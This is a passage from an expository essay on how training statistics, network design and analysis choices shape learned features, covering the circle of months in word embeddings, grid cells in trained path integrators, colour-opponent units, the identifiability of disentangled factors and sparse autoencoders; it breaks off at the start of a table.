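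4. The best embedding in a few dimensions uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues. If the slowest pair leads, each month gets a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, which puts it on a circle.

A year with four seasons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the entry is 3 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones.

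| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 8 in every row, so its eigenvalue is 8. It has the same value for every season, so it contains no information about their arrangement, and subtracting the average embedding removes it. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 3 − 1 = 2 for winter, 2 − 2 = 0 for spring, 1 − 3 = −2 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is the original pattern doubled, so its eigenvalue is 2. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.

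The coordinates from the equal pair place the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Their inner products are 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The constant pattern adds 2 to each inner product, which restores the original table exactly.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the circle comes first, which happens only because co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. If opposite seasons had an entry of 2 and neighbours 1, the table would still be circulant, but (1, −1, 1, −1) would have the largest eigenvalue after the constant, so the main division would be winter and summer against spring and autumn. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially. For that case, Karkada and colleagues calculate the size of each wave as √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where k is the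 wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. Higher-frequency waves are smaller but still present. With twelve months, the wave that repeats twice a year bends the circle into a saddle, which would account for at least some of the bending that Modell and colleagues saw.

### Why years form an open curve

Unlike months, years do not wrap around. In a table for 1700 to 2020, the first and last years are the furthest apart, and years near the ends have neighbours on only one side. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they do not have to complete a whole number of cycles, and they no longer come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

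Suppose a matrix for four successive decades has entries of 3 for a decade with itself and 2, 1 and 0 for decades one, two and three steps apart. After centring, the leading pattern falls steadily across the decades, with values of about 1.2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.2. The second pattern is high at both ends and low in the middle, with values of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Plotting the second pattern against the first places the decades on a U.

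The steady pattern also explains why researchers can estimate a date from a simple weighted sum of a model's activations, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. The same reasoning works in two dimensions. When Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, they got slow waves across the map, similar to those in real embeddings.

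### Tests on Wikipedia and on a large model

Karkada and colleagues built their table from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated the rate of decay from the counts, predicted the shapes and compared them with the embeddings. The predictions usually missed the absolute size of the waves but got their frequencies and relative sizes right. Because the team calculated the embeddings directly from the table instead of training them step by step, the match mainly tests whether real text has the symmetry. Earlier work had shown that a trained program reaches nearly the same embeddings.

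In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) analyzed the months in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.35 after the team shuffled the month labels.

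The shapes deviate where the symmetry fails, and these exceptions may be better evidence than the fit. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles discuss. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the axes.

They then compared the predictions with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and found similar shapes. When the input is only the word "May", its representation stays off the circle in every layer, but when the input is "The month of the year is May", the representation of "May" moves towards the circle from layer to layer. A fixed embedding cannot change in this way, and the theory does not cover it. Gemma also represents 1735 and 1835 as similar because it receives numbers one digit at a time and the two years end in the same digits.

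### Deleting the evidence that months go together

The months still form a circle in the right order when the counts for pairs of months are removed, so the circle does not depend on those counts. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they left the text alone and set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to its chance value. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then calculated, the inner products between months closely matched the deleted entries.

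The edit changed 144 of 625 million entries. "Ski" still occurred more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August than with December. December and January have similar relations to many such words. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words has room mainly for patterns that many words share, so it gives the two months similar positions even without a count that links them. According to the simplified theory, an embedding with 25,000 dimensions would have reproduced the edited entries exactly, and the circle would have disappeared.

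A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, again without the month–month counts. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not recover it. The team had used the month embeddings to find the seasonal words, which made success more likely. But adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

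Karkada and colleagues infer that a latent variable, the time of year, lies behind the counts. In their model, each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

p(i | t) = p(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on the gap between tᵢ and tⱼ. The symmetry that the first derivation assumed then follows from the model. The eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words, so in a large vocabulary a change to 144 entries hardly matters.

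This shows that a seasonal variable would be enough to produce the circle and its robustness. But the model simplifies English by spreading the peaks evenly over the year and giving every word the same rise and fall. In English, "Christmas" presumably has a much sharper peak than "beach".

### The same counts without a circle

The circle also depends on the learner, which has to turn co-occurrence into inner products and has limited room to do it.

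In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the learner. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct it, on twelve artificial features with month-like cyclic correlations. One version replaced negative outputs with zero. When its narrow layer had fewer than six units, the features formed a circle. With six to ten units they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve each feature had its own direction at right angles to the others. The twelve-unit network reconstructed its input almost perfectly without a circle.

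On real Wikipedia text, an autoencoder with 10,000 words and 1,000 units arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" beside the months they occur with. As the layer grew wider, the circle disappeared before the ordered arrangement of Roman numerals did. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training language models, favours arrangements that exploit correlations. The circle is therefore possible because of the counts, but it appears because of the learner's inductive bias towards economical solutions.

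A circle can also arise without differences in how often words occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number in the training data was equally likely to occur with any other, but a circle still formed because the answers wrap round. Finding a circle inside a network therefore doesn't show whether word statistics or the task produced it.

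### What the models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues showed that the models use their circles. They replaced a month's position on the circle with another month's, set the rest of the activation to its average, and found that in early layers this changed the answer to a calendar sum almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, rather than by moving round the circle. To find the month six months after August, it in effect computes 8 + 6 = 14, then converts the sum back into a position on the circle in late layers. The findings are compatible if later layers use the circle to identify the month but not to do the addition.

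The positions between the points on the ring may mean little. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday towards Sunday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with explicit clock times. The time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

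That is consistent with the derivation, which assigns positions only to words, not to the gaps. Text can fill the gaps if it has words for them. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, 365 dates formed a closed loop.

### Seasons, calendars and writers

The evidence so far concerns recorded text, but part of the pattern in that text comes from the seasons. Winter returns every year whether or not anyone writes about it, which is presumably why "ski" often appears near "December". The division of the year into twelve months, their names and the placing of Christmas in December are conventions, and writers who share them also tend to mention neighbouring months together.

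Convention alone can produce a circle, since the models also put weekdays on one and nothing in nature repeats in step with the seven-day week. For months in English, convention and the seasons coincide because the calendar follows the sun. The Islamic calendar would separate them. Its twelve months also recur in a fixed order, but its year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so each month drifts through the seasons. If embeddings trained on text that uses this calendar placed its months on a circle, weather words could not explain the circle, though festivals might.

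The dataset can also hide a structure that exists in the world. Earlier researchers had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations roughly as they lie on the celestial sphere, and Storan and colleagues looked for the source in text. In their 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with closeness in the sky (0.01), because other meanings of the names dominated the counts. In four star-gazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.45, and embeddings from the guides roughly reproduced the sphere. The team had chosen those four from 24 astronomy books because their counts tracked closeness in the sky, so the result shows only that some writing about stars carries the pattern.

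## Grid cells and colour-opponent units in artificial networks

Prieto and colleagues removed the circle of months by widening one layer of an autoencoder without changing the text. Design choices also affect two features that some artificial networks share with animal brains. Grid cells help mammals keep track of where they are. Networks that learn the same task seldom develop similar units unless the designer adds something to the task. Colour-opponent units, which are excited by one part of the spectrum and inhibited by another, become more common when the designer narrows the second layer of an image network.

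### Neurons that fire on a lattice

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor. These places form a triangular lattice, also called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation but different offsets, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has only a few modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

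A grid cell responds alike at two places one lattice step apart, even if the places have nothing else in common. Position is a selected feature, because the cells register differences in it. Nothing on the floor repeats as the cell's response does, so the repeating pattern is an added feature. Which part of the observer adds it is still an open question.

The lattice probably serves path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration. A module also suits the task, because a step north should shift activity from one cell to the cell whose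 lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is in the room. But a single module can't distinguish places one lattice spacing apart, so the brain needs several modules with different spacings.

Researchers can train a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step, to do path integration, which means working out where it ends up from a starting position and a series of velocities. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) proposed a mathematical explanation, and a 2020 version of the work stated that hexagonal grids "arise generically" in such networks. If that were right, the path-integration task alone would explain the hexagonal pattern.

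### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the type of recurrent network, the non-linear function, the optimiser, the random starting weights and several other settings. They also varied the target code, which is the format in which the network outputs its position.

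Different target codes can specify the same position. The simplest is a pair of coordinates. Another uses many output units, each with its own preferred place. Each unit's target value is highest at that place and falls off around it in a Gaussian bump. The code that Sorscher and colleagues used subtracts a wider bump from a narrow one, so that a ring of negative values surrounds each peak. This is called a difference of softmaxes, because a function called softmax scales each set of bumps to a fixed total.

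Most of the networks learned to track position with an error below 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even under a lenient criterion that counted a network as a possible success if a single unit scored above 0.8 on a measure of hexagonal symmetry. Lattices sometimes appeared in networks trained to output a difference of softmaxes, but not in those trained to output coordinates or plain bumps.

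We can't infer how likely a network is to develop grid cells from how few did in this study, because there is no natural way to sample from all possible designs. The team concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have raised the number. But thousands of networks tracked position well without grid cells, which refutes the claim that path integration generically produces them.

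### How the target code produces the lattice

The theory that explains the lattice starts from the target code and ignores movement altogether. It resembles the derivation of the circle of months:

1. The network computes each output as a weighted sum of its hidden units' activations. Each hidden unit therefore has to supply a pattern of activity over the floor, and weighted sums of these patterns have to reproduce the targets.
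2. Make a table Σ with a row and a column for every place on the floor, in which each entry records how similar the targets are at two places. If all the bumps have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, the entry depends only on the displacement between the places. This is the translation symmetry that the table of months had, now in two dimensions.
3. The eigenvectors of such a table are again waves. On a floor, a wave is a set of parallel stripes. In the theory, training changes a unit's pattern g according to dg/dt = Σg − λg, where λ is a constant that restrains growth. The wave with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest.
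4. A wave's eigenvalue is the square of the amount of that wave in the bump. Suppose that the narrow bump is one unit wide, the wide one is two units wide, and both have the same volume. At frequencies of 0, 1 and 2, the narrow bump contains 1, 0.61 and 0.14 of each wave, and the wide one contains 1, 0.14 and almost 0. With the narrow bump alone, frequency 0 wins, which is a uniform pattern without stripes. Subtracting the wide bump leaves 0, 0.47 and just under 0.14, so stripes with an intermediate spacing win.
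5. Since the bumps are round, stripes in every direction do equally well, and a unit can combine several sets. If activations can't be negative, the theory favours three sets at 60 degrees to one another. Their sum reaches 3 where the crests meet but never falls below −1.5, so cutting off the negative values loses relatively little. The crests meet at the points of a triangular lattice.

The designer who chooses the widths of the bumps therefore also chooses the spacing of the lattice. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete confirmed that the spacing grew with the width of the target. They also found that almost every network had only one spacing, where a brain has several. When they gave the targets several peaks and a range of widths, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but developed no grid cells. (Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire at one or a few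 places, and the earlier papers had treated the targets as a model of them.)

Small details also affect whether grids appear. According to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, the papers by Sorscher's group described the two bumps as equal in height, but the code gave them equal volumes. With equal heights, the wide bump in the example would have four times the volume of the narrow one, and the uniform pattern would prevail. Networks trained with equal heights developed no grids. Even when the team chose heights and widths for which the theory predicts a lattice, only one of 1,086 runs beat the difference of softmaxes. Two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point failed.

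### A reply and a second round

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the results agree entirely with their theory, because hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly when it predicts them and fail to emerge when it predicts their absence. On this view, a network that learns plain bumps without a lattice supports the theory just as a network with a lattice does. The summary of the group's longer account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists non-negative firing and a centre-surround structure as conditions for hexagonal grids.

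In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that their critics had mistaken their complaint for one about fine-tuning. Their objection was that the designers had built the lattice into the target, though it does not improve position tracking, and had then presented it as a result of the task. They also disputed some of the evidence. The reply had shown that grids survive changes in target width between 11 and 13 centimetres, but they proved fragile over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres. The code released with the reply produced square lattices from plain bumps, but only with a high learning rate, a particular optimiser and half of the units randomly switched off during training. Without these settings, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position.

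The theory is better at predicting when lattices won't appear than when they will. Lattices almost never appeared unless the targets had the right mixture of frequencies, but even those targets often failed to produce them. The theory also predicts that non-negative units tend to form hexagonal lattices rather than square ones, but Schaeffer and colleagues found both in the same networks.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both groups accept that a network can track position without grid cells, that the target code strongly affects whether it develops them, and that this training set-up does not reproduce the brain's several modules. They disagree about how much we can learn about the brain from this set-up. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin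 from those in trained networks, because the theory requires place cells with a ring of inhibition and perfectly even coverage. Later papers have suggested that the targets might correspond to some other biological quantity.

Dorrell and Whittington consider sensitivity to settings a minor objection, since the brain could have the right settings. They consider the shape of the targets a more serious one, because nobody has observed place cells with the required ring.

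### What path integration adds

Later models suggest that the task of path integration gives the hexagonal lattices a common orientation but is not needed to produce them. When researchers optimise only the code for position, they get hexagonal lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, a split that real modules do not show. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding path integration aligns the lattices.

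Designers can also obtain lattices without the ring. Xu and colleagues (2022) used plain bumps but required equal steps across the floor to produce equal changes in the activations, and the lattice disappeared when they removed this requirement. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) dropped the target code and trained networks to keep the activations for different places well apart, along with several other constraints. These networks developed more than one module. Dorrell and Whittington attribute this to an objective that stops rewarding separation once two places are easy to tell apart, so that training concentrates on the pairs that are still hard to distinguish. Objectives that keep rewarding greater separation tend to produce place cells or a single module.

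A grid unit in an artificial network may do a different job from a grid cell in the brain, even if its lattice looks right. In ordinary recurrent networks, units with striped patterns appear to track position, and the network can do so without its grid units. Measurements of connections in the entorhinal cortex fit a different mechanism, in which each grid cell excites cells that respond to both place and direction of movement, and these pass the activity on to the grid cell whose lattice lies one step further in that direction.

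Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless conclude that grid cells emerge robustly from the combination of path integration, an accurate code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. They add that nobody yet knows exactly which constraints are necessary. In one of the peer reviews that *eLife* published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a reviewer raises the risk of circularity. Researchers can use a model to test what grid cells are for if they take the biological constraints as given, or to find the constraints if they already know what grid cells are for. If they adjust both the constraints and the assumed function until a lattice appears, the model is much weaker evidence for either.

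### Colour-opponent units and a narrow layer

The designers of the grid-cell models knew what they hoped to find. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) changed the number of units in one layer, which is less closely related to the outcome.

Their networks sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of object. Two layers represent the retina, and zero to four more represent the visual cortex. Each unit, or cell, applies one small filter across the whole image. The team varied the number of cells in the second layer (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32) and the number of cortex layers, and trained each combination ten times, for a total of 300 networks. Including the control experiments, they trained 2,490.

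To classify a cell, they showed the network uniform images in every whole-degree hue on the colour wheel and compared the cell's response to each with its response to a black image. A cell is colour-opponent if at least one hue raises its response above that baseline and another lowers it below. Neither effect has a minimum size, so a cell strongly excited by most hues and barely inhibited by one still counts.

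The share of opponent cells in the second layer rose as the layer became narrower, nearing 100% when it had only one cell. In most of the wider layers, up to half of the cells were non-opponent. One plausible reason is that a cell can distinguish more colours if its response can both rise above and fall below its resting level, which matters most when the layer has no other cells. The next layer had fewer opponent cells when the second layer was narrow. Harris and colleagues suggest that this next layer merely preserves the opponent code for later layers.

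They then changed the images and kept the range of widths.

| Change to the training images | What happened to colour opponency |
|---|---|
| Random order of the red, green and blue channels | Most of it disappeared |
| Photographs of house numbers | Less common, and rose only slightly in narrow layers |
| CIELAB coordinates instead of RGB | About as common as before, but with different preferred colours |
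| All hues rotated by 90 degrees | Most preferred colours moved to the nearest extremes of RGB, but one group moved by exactly 90 degrees |

Shuffling the colour channels keeps the pixel values in each picture but makes it impossible to tell red from blue reliably. House numbers are readable in any colour, and the networks that read them still reached over 90% accuracy. So cells became colour-opponent mainly when colour was consistent and helped with the task.

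The preferred colours have more than one source. Most opponent cells compared extremes of the RGB format, most often green against magenta, so their preferences come largely from how the file stores colour. A smaller group preferred orange-red. When the team rotated the hues of the photographs, this group's preference shifted with them to green, which suggests that it came from the photographs themselves. Something similar seems to hold in monkeys, whose early opponent cells align with the signals of the cone types.

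Two of the results need some caution. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, opponency declined quickly as the layer widened, but those networks classified only 5 to 20% of the images correctly, so the result is hard to interpret. Untrained networks had no opponent cells, which Harris and colleagues take as proof that training creates them. But if the constants added to each cell's input started at zero, as they often do, every cell would have responded to black with zero, and cells that can't go negative could never have fallen below that baseline, as an opponent cell must. When the team instead drew random weights with the same average and spread as trained ones, some opponent cells appeared, though without the usual organisation into layers. So training is responsible for the organisation, but perhaps not for every opponent cell.

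### What dependence on design shows

If a feature changes when the designer alters the network but keeps the same data and task, the data and task are not sufficient for it, though they may still be necessary. Harris and colleagues removed most colour opponency by shuffling the channels while keeping the design fixed, and made it more common by narrowing a layer while keeping the images fixed. One can't assign a percentage of the opponency to the layer and the rest to the photographs, just as one can't divide the area of a rectangle between its length and its width.

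A feature that depends on a network's design is not necessarily arbitrary. A lattice that appears only when activity is low and non-negative could be the best solution for any system with those limits, including a brain. This argument is harder to make for grid cells that depend on the difference of softmaxes, because no one has found that constraint in a brain.

The two cases also differ in how much of the result the designer built in. Narrowing a layer does not specify a colour or a direction of response, so the opponency that follows is evidence about how networks use limited capacity. The difference of softmaxes already contains the spacing of the lattice, so finding that spacing in the hidden units is much less surprising, though the hexagonal arrangement still needs explaining.

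### Evolution's design choices

An animal is also born with a design it did not learn. The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the eye has receptors, so it is an obvious counterpart to the narrow layer. The comparison is loose, because the narrowing is least severe in the part of the retina where people see detail best.

Depth may be another parallel between artificial networks and animals. The most common output cells in the human retina respond almost linearly to light, while the most common in the mouse are non-linear detectors that may warn of predators overhead. Lindsey and colleagues, who devised the retina network in 2019, attributed this difference to the greater depth of the primate visual system, and found that deeper networks learned more linear early layers. Harris and colleagues saw the same tendency in colour, where deep networks with a narrow second layer compared colour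 channels in a simple way and shallow networks with a wide one responded to hue in more complicated ways. But mice and primates differ in many other ways, so depth may not explain the difference between their retinas.

The inference is different for evolution because natural selection could favour a lattice only through its effects, such as helping animals find their way home using little energy. The engineers who chose the difference of softmaxes already knew about grid cells. Selection also depended on the surroundings in which earlier generations lived, so even a feature that comes from inborn wiring may partly reflect the world.

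Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete stress that different tasks can lead to the same representation, so finding grid cells in a brain does not reveal what evolution selected for. They also stress that one task can have many solutions, so knowing that an animal has to track its position would not have been enough to predict grid cells. Researchers would also need to know the brain's constraints, such as how many neurons are available and how much energy they can use.

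## How the method of analysis shapes the features it finds

Grid cells and colour-opponent units depend partly on choices that designers make before training. Researchers make further choices when they study a trained network, because they need a tool to break its activations into features. They can break down the same activations in many ways, and two mathematical results show that the data alone cannot determine which to use.

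### Two swans and a duckling

Suppose there are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. One apparently neutral measure of how similar two birds are is the number of predicates true of both. If predicates true of the same birds count as one, there are eight: one true of no bird, three true of one bird each, three true of two birds each, and one true of all three.

A and B share two of the eight predicates, one true of only A and B and the other true of all three objects. A and C also share two, as do B and C, so by this count the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. The ugly duckling theorem of 1969 generalises this result. A predicate that is true of both members of a pair can be true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects, so any two of n objects share 2^(n−2) predicates. Among ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates.

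The swans count as more alike only if some predicates have more weight than others. If the predicate true of just A and B is "white" and it counts five times, the swans' shared predicates total 6, while those of each other pair still total 2. But that weight doesn't come from the list of birds, and leaving a predicate out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe later proved a more general theorem that also covers Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both predicates equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

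Real observers never give every predicate the same weight. Human observers, for example, give ultraviolet markings zero weight. An analyst who compares activations by straight-line distance counts every unit equally, but this isn't neutral, because the distances depend on each unit's scale. If someone multiplies one unit's output by ten and divides the next layer's weights on that unit by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but inputs that differ in that unit are now much further apart.

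### The rotation problem

Suppose a computer draws discs that vary in size and brightness. Let a be a disc's size and b its brightness, each measured from the average, and let both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. The two factors are independent, so knowing a disc's size is no help in guessing its brightness. Now define two new quantities:

u = (a + b) / √2

v = (a − b) / √2

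A disc with a = 1.2 and b = 0.4 has a u of about 1.13 and a v of about 0.57. We can calculate a and b from u and v, so the new pair contains the same information. Both u and v have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are Gaussian, this means they are independent, as a and b are. The disc is also equally probable under either description, because the probability depends only on the sum of the squares, which is 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.6 for a and b, and 1.28 + 0.32 = 1.6 for u and v.

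On a plot of size against brightness, the discs form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The discs could therefore have come from a program that varies size and brightness separately, or from one with a control that makes discs larger and brighter and another that makes them larger and darker. Drawing more discs does not help to tell which program produced them.

Both u and v correspond to real differences between discs, so they are selected features just as a and b are. The data determine the plane in which the discs vary, but the analyst chooses the axes. Some features do not depend on that choice. For example, rotating the circle of months moves January but preserves the ring and the order of the months.

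### Twelve thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem with the discs is general and not limited to distributions as symmetrical as the Gaussian. At the time, many researchers hoped that networks trained on unlabelled data could learn "disentangled" representations, in which each number tracks one factor, such as the size or position of an object.

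The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose distributions have a density, which roughly means that they vary continuously. There are infinitely many reversible ways to mix such factors so that a change in any one of them changes every new one, while the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old. The proof constructs these mixtures in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
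2. Replace each percentile with the value that a Gaussian quantity has at that percentile.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values, as with the discs.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have values of 0.9 and 0.5 in one example. These values are also their percentiles, which correspond to Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. The rotation to u and v turns both Gaussian values into 0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.82 for both. Over many examples, the new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one program produces pictures from the old factors, another can produce the same pictures from the new ones by first recovering the old factors. A method that receives only the pictures cannot distinguish the two programs.

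Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment with variational autoencoders, the leading method at the time. The narrow layer of these autoencoders held only ten numbers per image, and a penalty kept those numbers close to independent Gaussians. Rotation does not change this distribution, so anything that favours the right axes has to come from another part of the design.

The team trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They compared six versions of the method, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine random details of training such as the starting weights. On average, the choice of version explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Version and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed, which often had enough effect for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with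 a good setting.

A researcher without labels cannot tell which runs scored well by chance, because computing the scores requires the true factors. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset and applied to another produced a model that matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended account of the work, reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

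Although the theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary data, a method could still work on the data we have, because real scenes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. But the bias has to match how the data arose, and a good fit to the pictures is not enough to show that it does.

### Which assumptions restore identifiability

Concepts are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible set, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check this. It separates assumptions about how concepts vary from assumptions about how they combine to produce activations. Any rival set of concepts is a transformation of the original set, so the concepts are identifiable if only trivial transformations satisfy both groups of assumptions.

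One sufficient set of assumptions comes from independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. The first assumption is that each activation is a weighted sum of the concepts. This excludes curved mixtures like those in the proof by Locatello and colleagues, but the concepts could still be weighted sums of some other set. The second is that the concepts in each set are independent and have a variance of 1, so the two sets can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The third is that at most one concept is Gaussian, which rules out every rotation that mixes them.

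The last step is easiest to see when size and brightness each have only two values, 1 and −1, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Size (a) | Brightness (b) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The covariance of u and v is still zero, but v is zero whenever u is nonzero. Knowing one now helps predict the other, so they are not independent. An analyst who assumes independent factors can therefore reject u and v.

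Sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts are present at a time, also works, even when there are more concepts than activation dimensions. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and contains just one of three concepts, in varying amounts. The activations then lie on three lines through the origin, one per concept, and a plot shows their directions. If up to s concepts can be present at a time, the lines become flat sheets of s dimensions. Squires and Ravikumar show that the directions are still identifiable, apart from their order and scale, if no direction in any set of 2s directions is a weighted sum of the others.

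That result assumes unlimited data in which every combination of s concepts can occur, and a network that adds concepts up in this way. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case where no model in the assumed family fits the data, which may well be the normal case for language models.

Outside information can replace some of these assumptions. If a disc's size falls from 1.2 to 0.2 while its brightness stays at 0.4, u and v both fall by 0.71. An analyst who knows that only one factor changed between the two pictures can therefore rule out u and v, even if all the factors are Gaussian. Video sometimes provides this information, because objects often move without changing colour.

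### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are among the most widely used tools for finding concepts in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in which every item is a direction. It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the activation x into a code z = g(Wᵀx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and g is a non-linear function. The code has one entry for each dictionary item, and most entries are zero.
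2. The decoder multiplies each item by its entry and adds the results, x̂ = Dz + c, where D is the dictionary and c is another list of constants.
3. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the entries. The analyst chooses the penalty's strength, λ. The analyst also limits the length of the dictionary items, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using long items and tiny entries. After training, the analyst looks at the inputs that make an entry large and names the item accordingly. Researchers have found items for the Golden Gate Bridge and Hebrew script this way.

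When two explanations fit equally well, the penalty can determine which one the method finds. Suppose an activation is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains "red" as (1, 0), "circle" as (0, 1) and "red circle" as (0.71, 0.71). Entries of 2 each for "red" and "circle" reproduce the activation exactly, with a penalty of 4λ. A single entry of 2.83 for "red circle" also reproduces it, with a penalty of only 2.83λ, which favours the combined item. If the number of items is limited, the outcome also depends on how often red things are circles, since separate items are more useful when the two properties often occur apart.

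The guarantee for sparse concepts does not automatically apply to a typical sparse autoencoder, because its design does not enforce the condition on sets of 2s directions. Squires and Ravikumar note that analysts can instead run checks on the finished dictionary.

### What each variant can isolate

The main variants of the sparse autoencoder differ in the function g. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of g limits which concepts an item can isolate. An item can stand for one concept only if the region of activation space where its entry is above zero includes that concept's activations and excludes all others. Because g limits the shapes this region can take, choosing g amounts to making an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts.

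| Variant | What g does | Region in which an item is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
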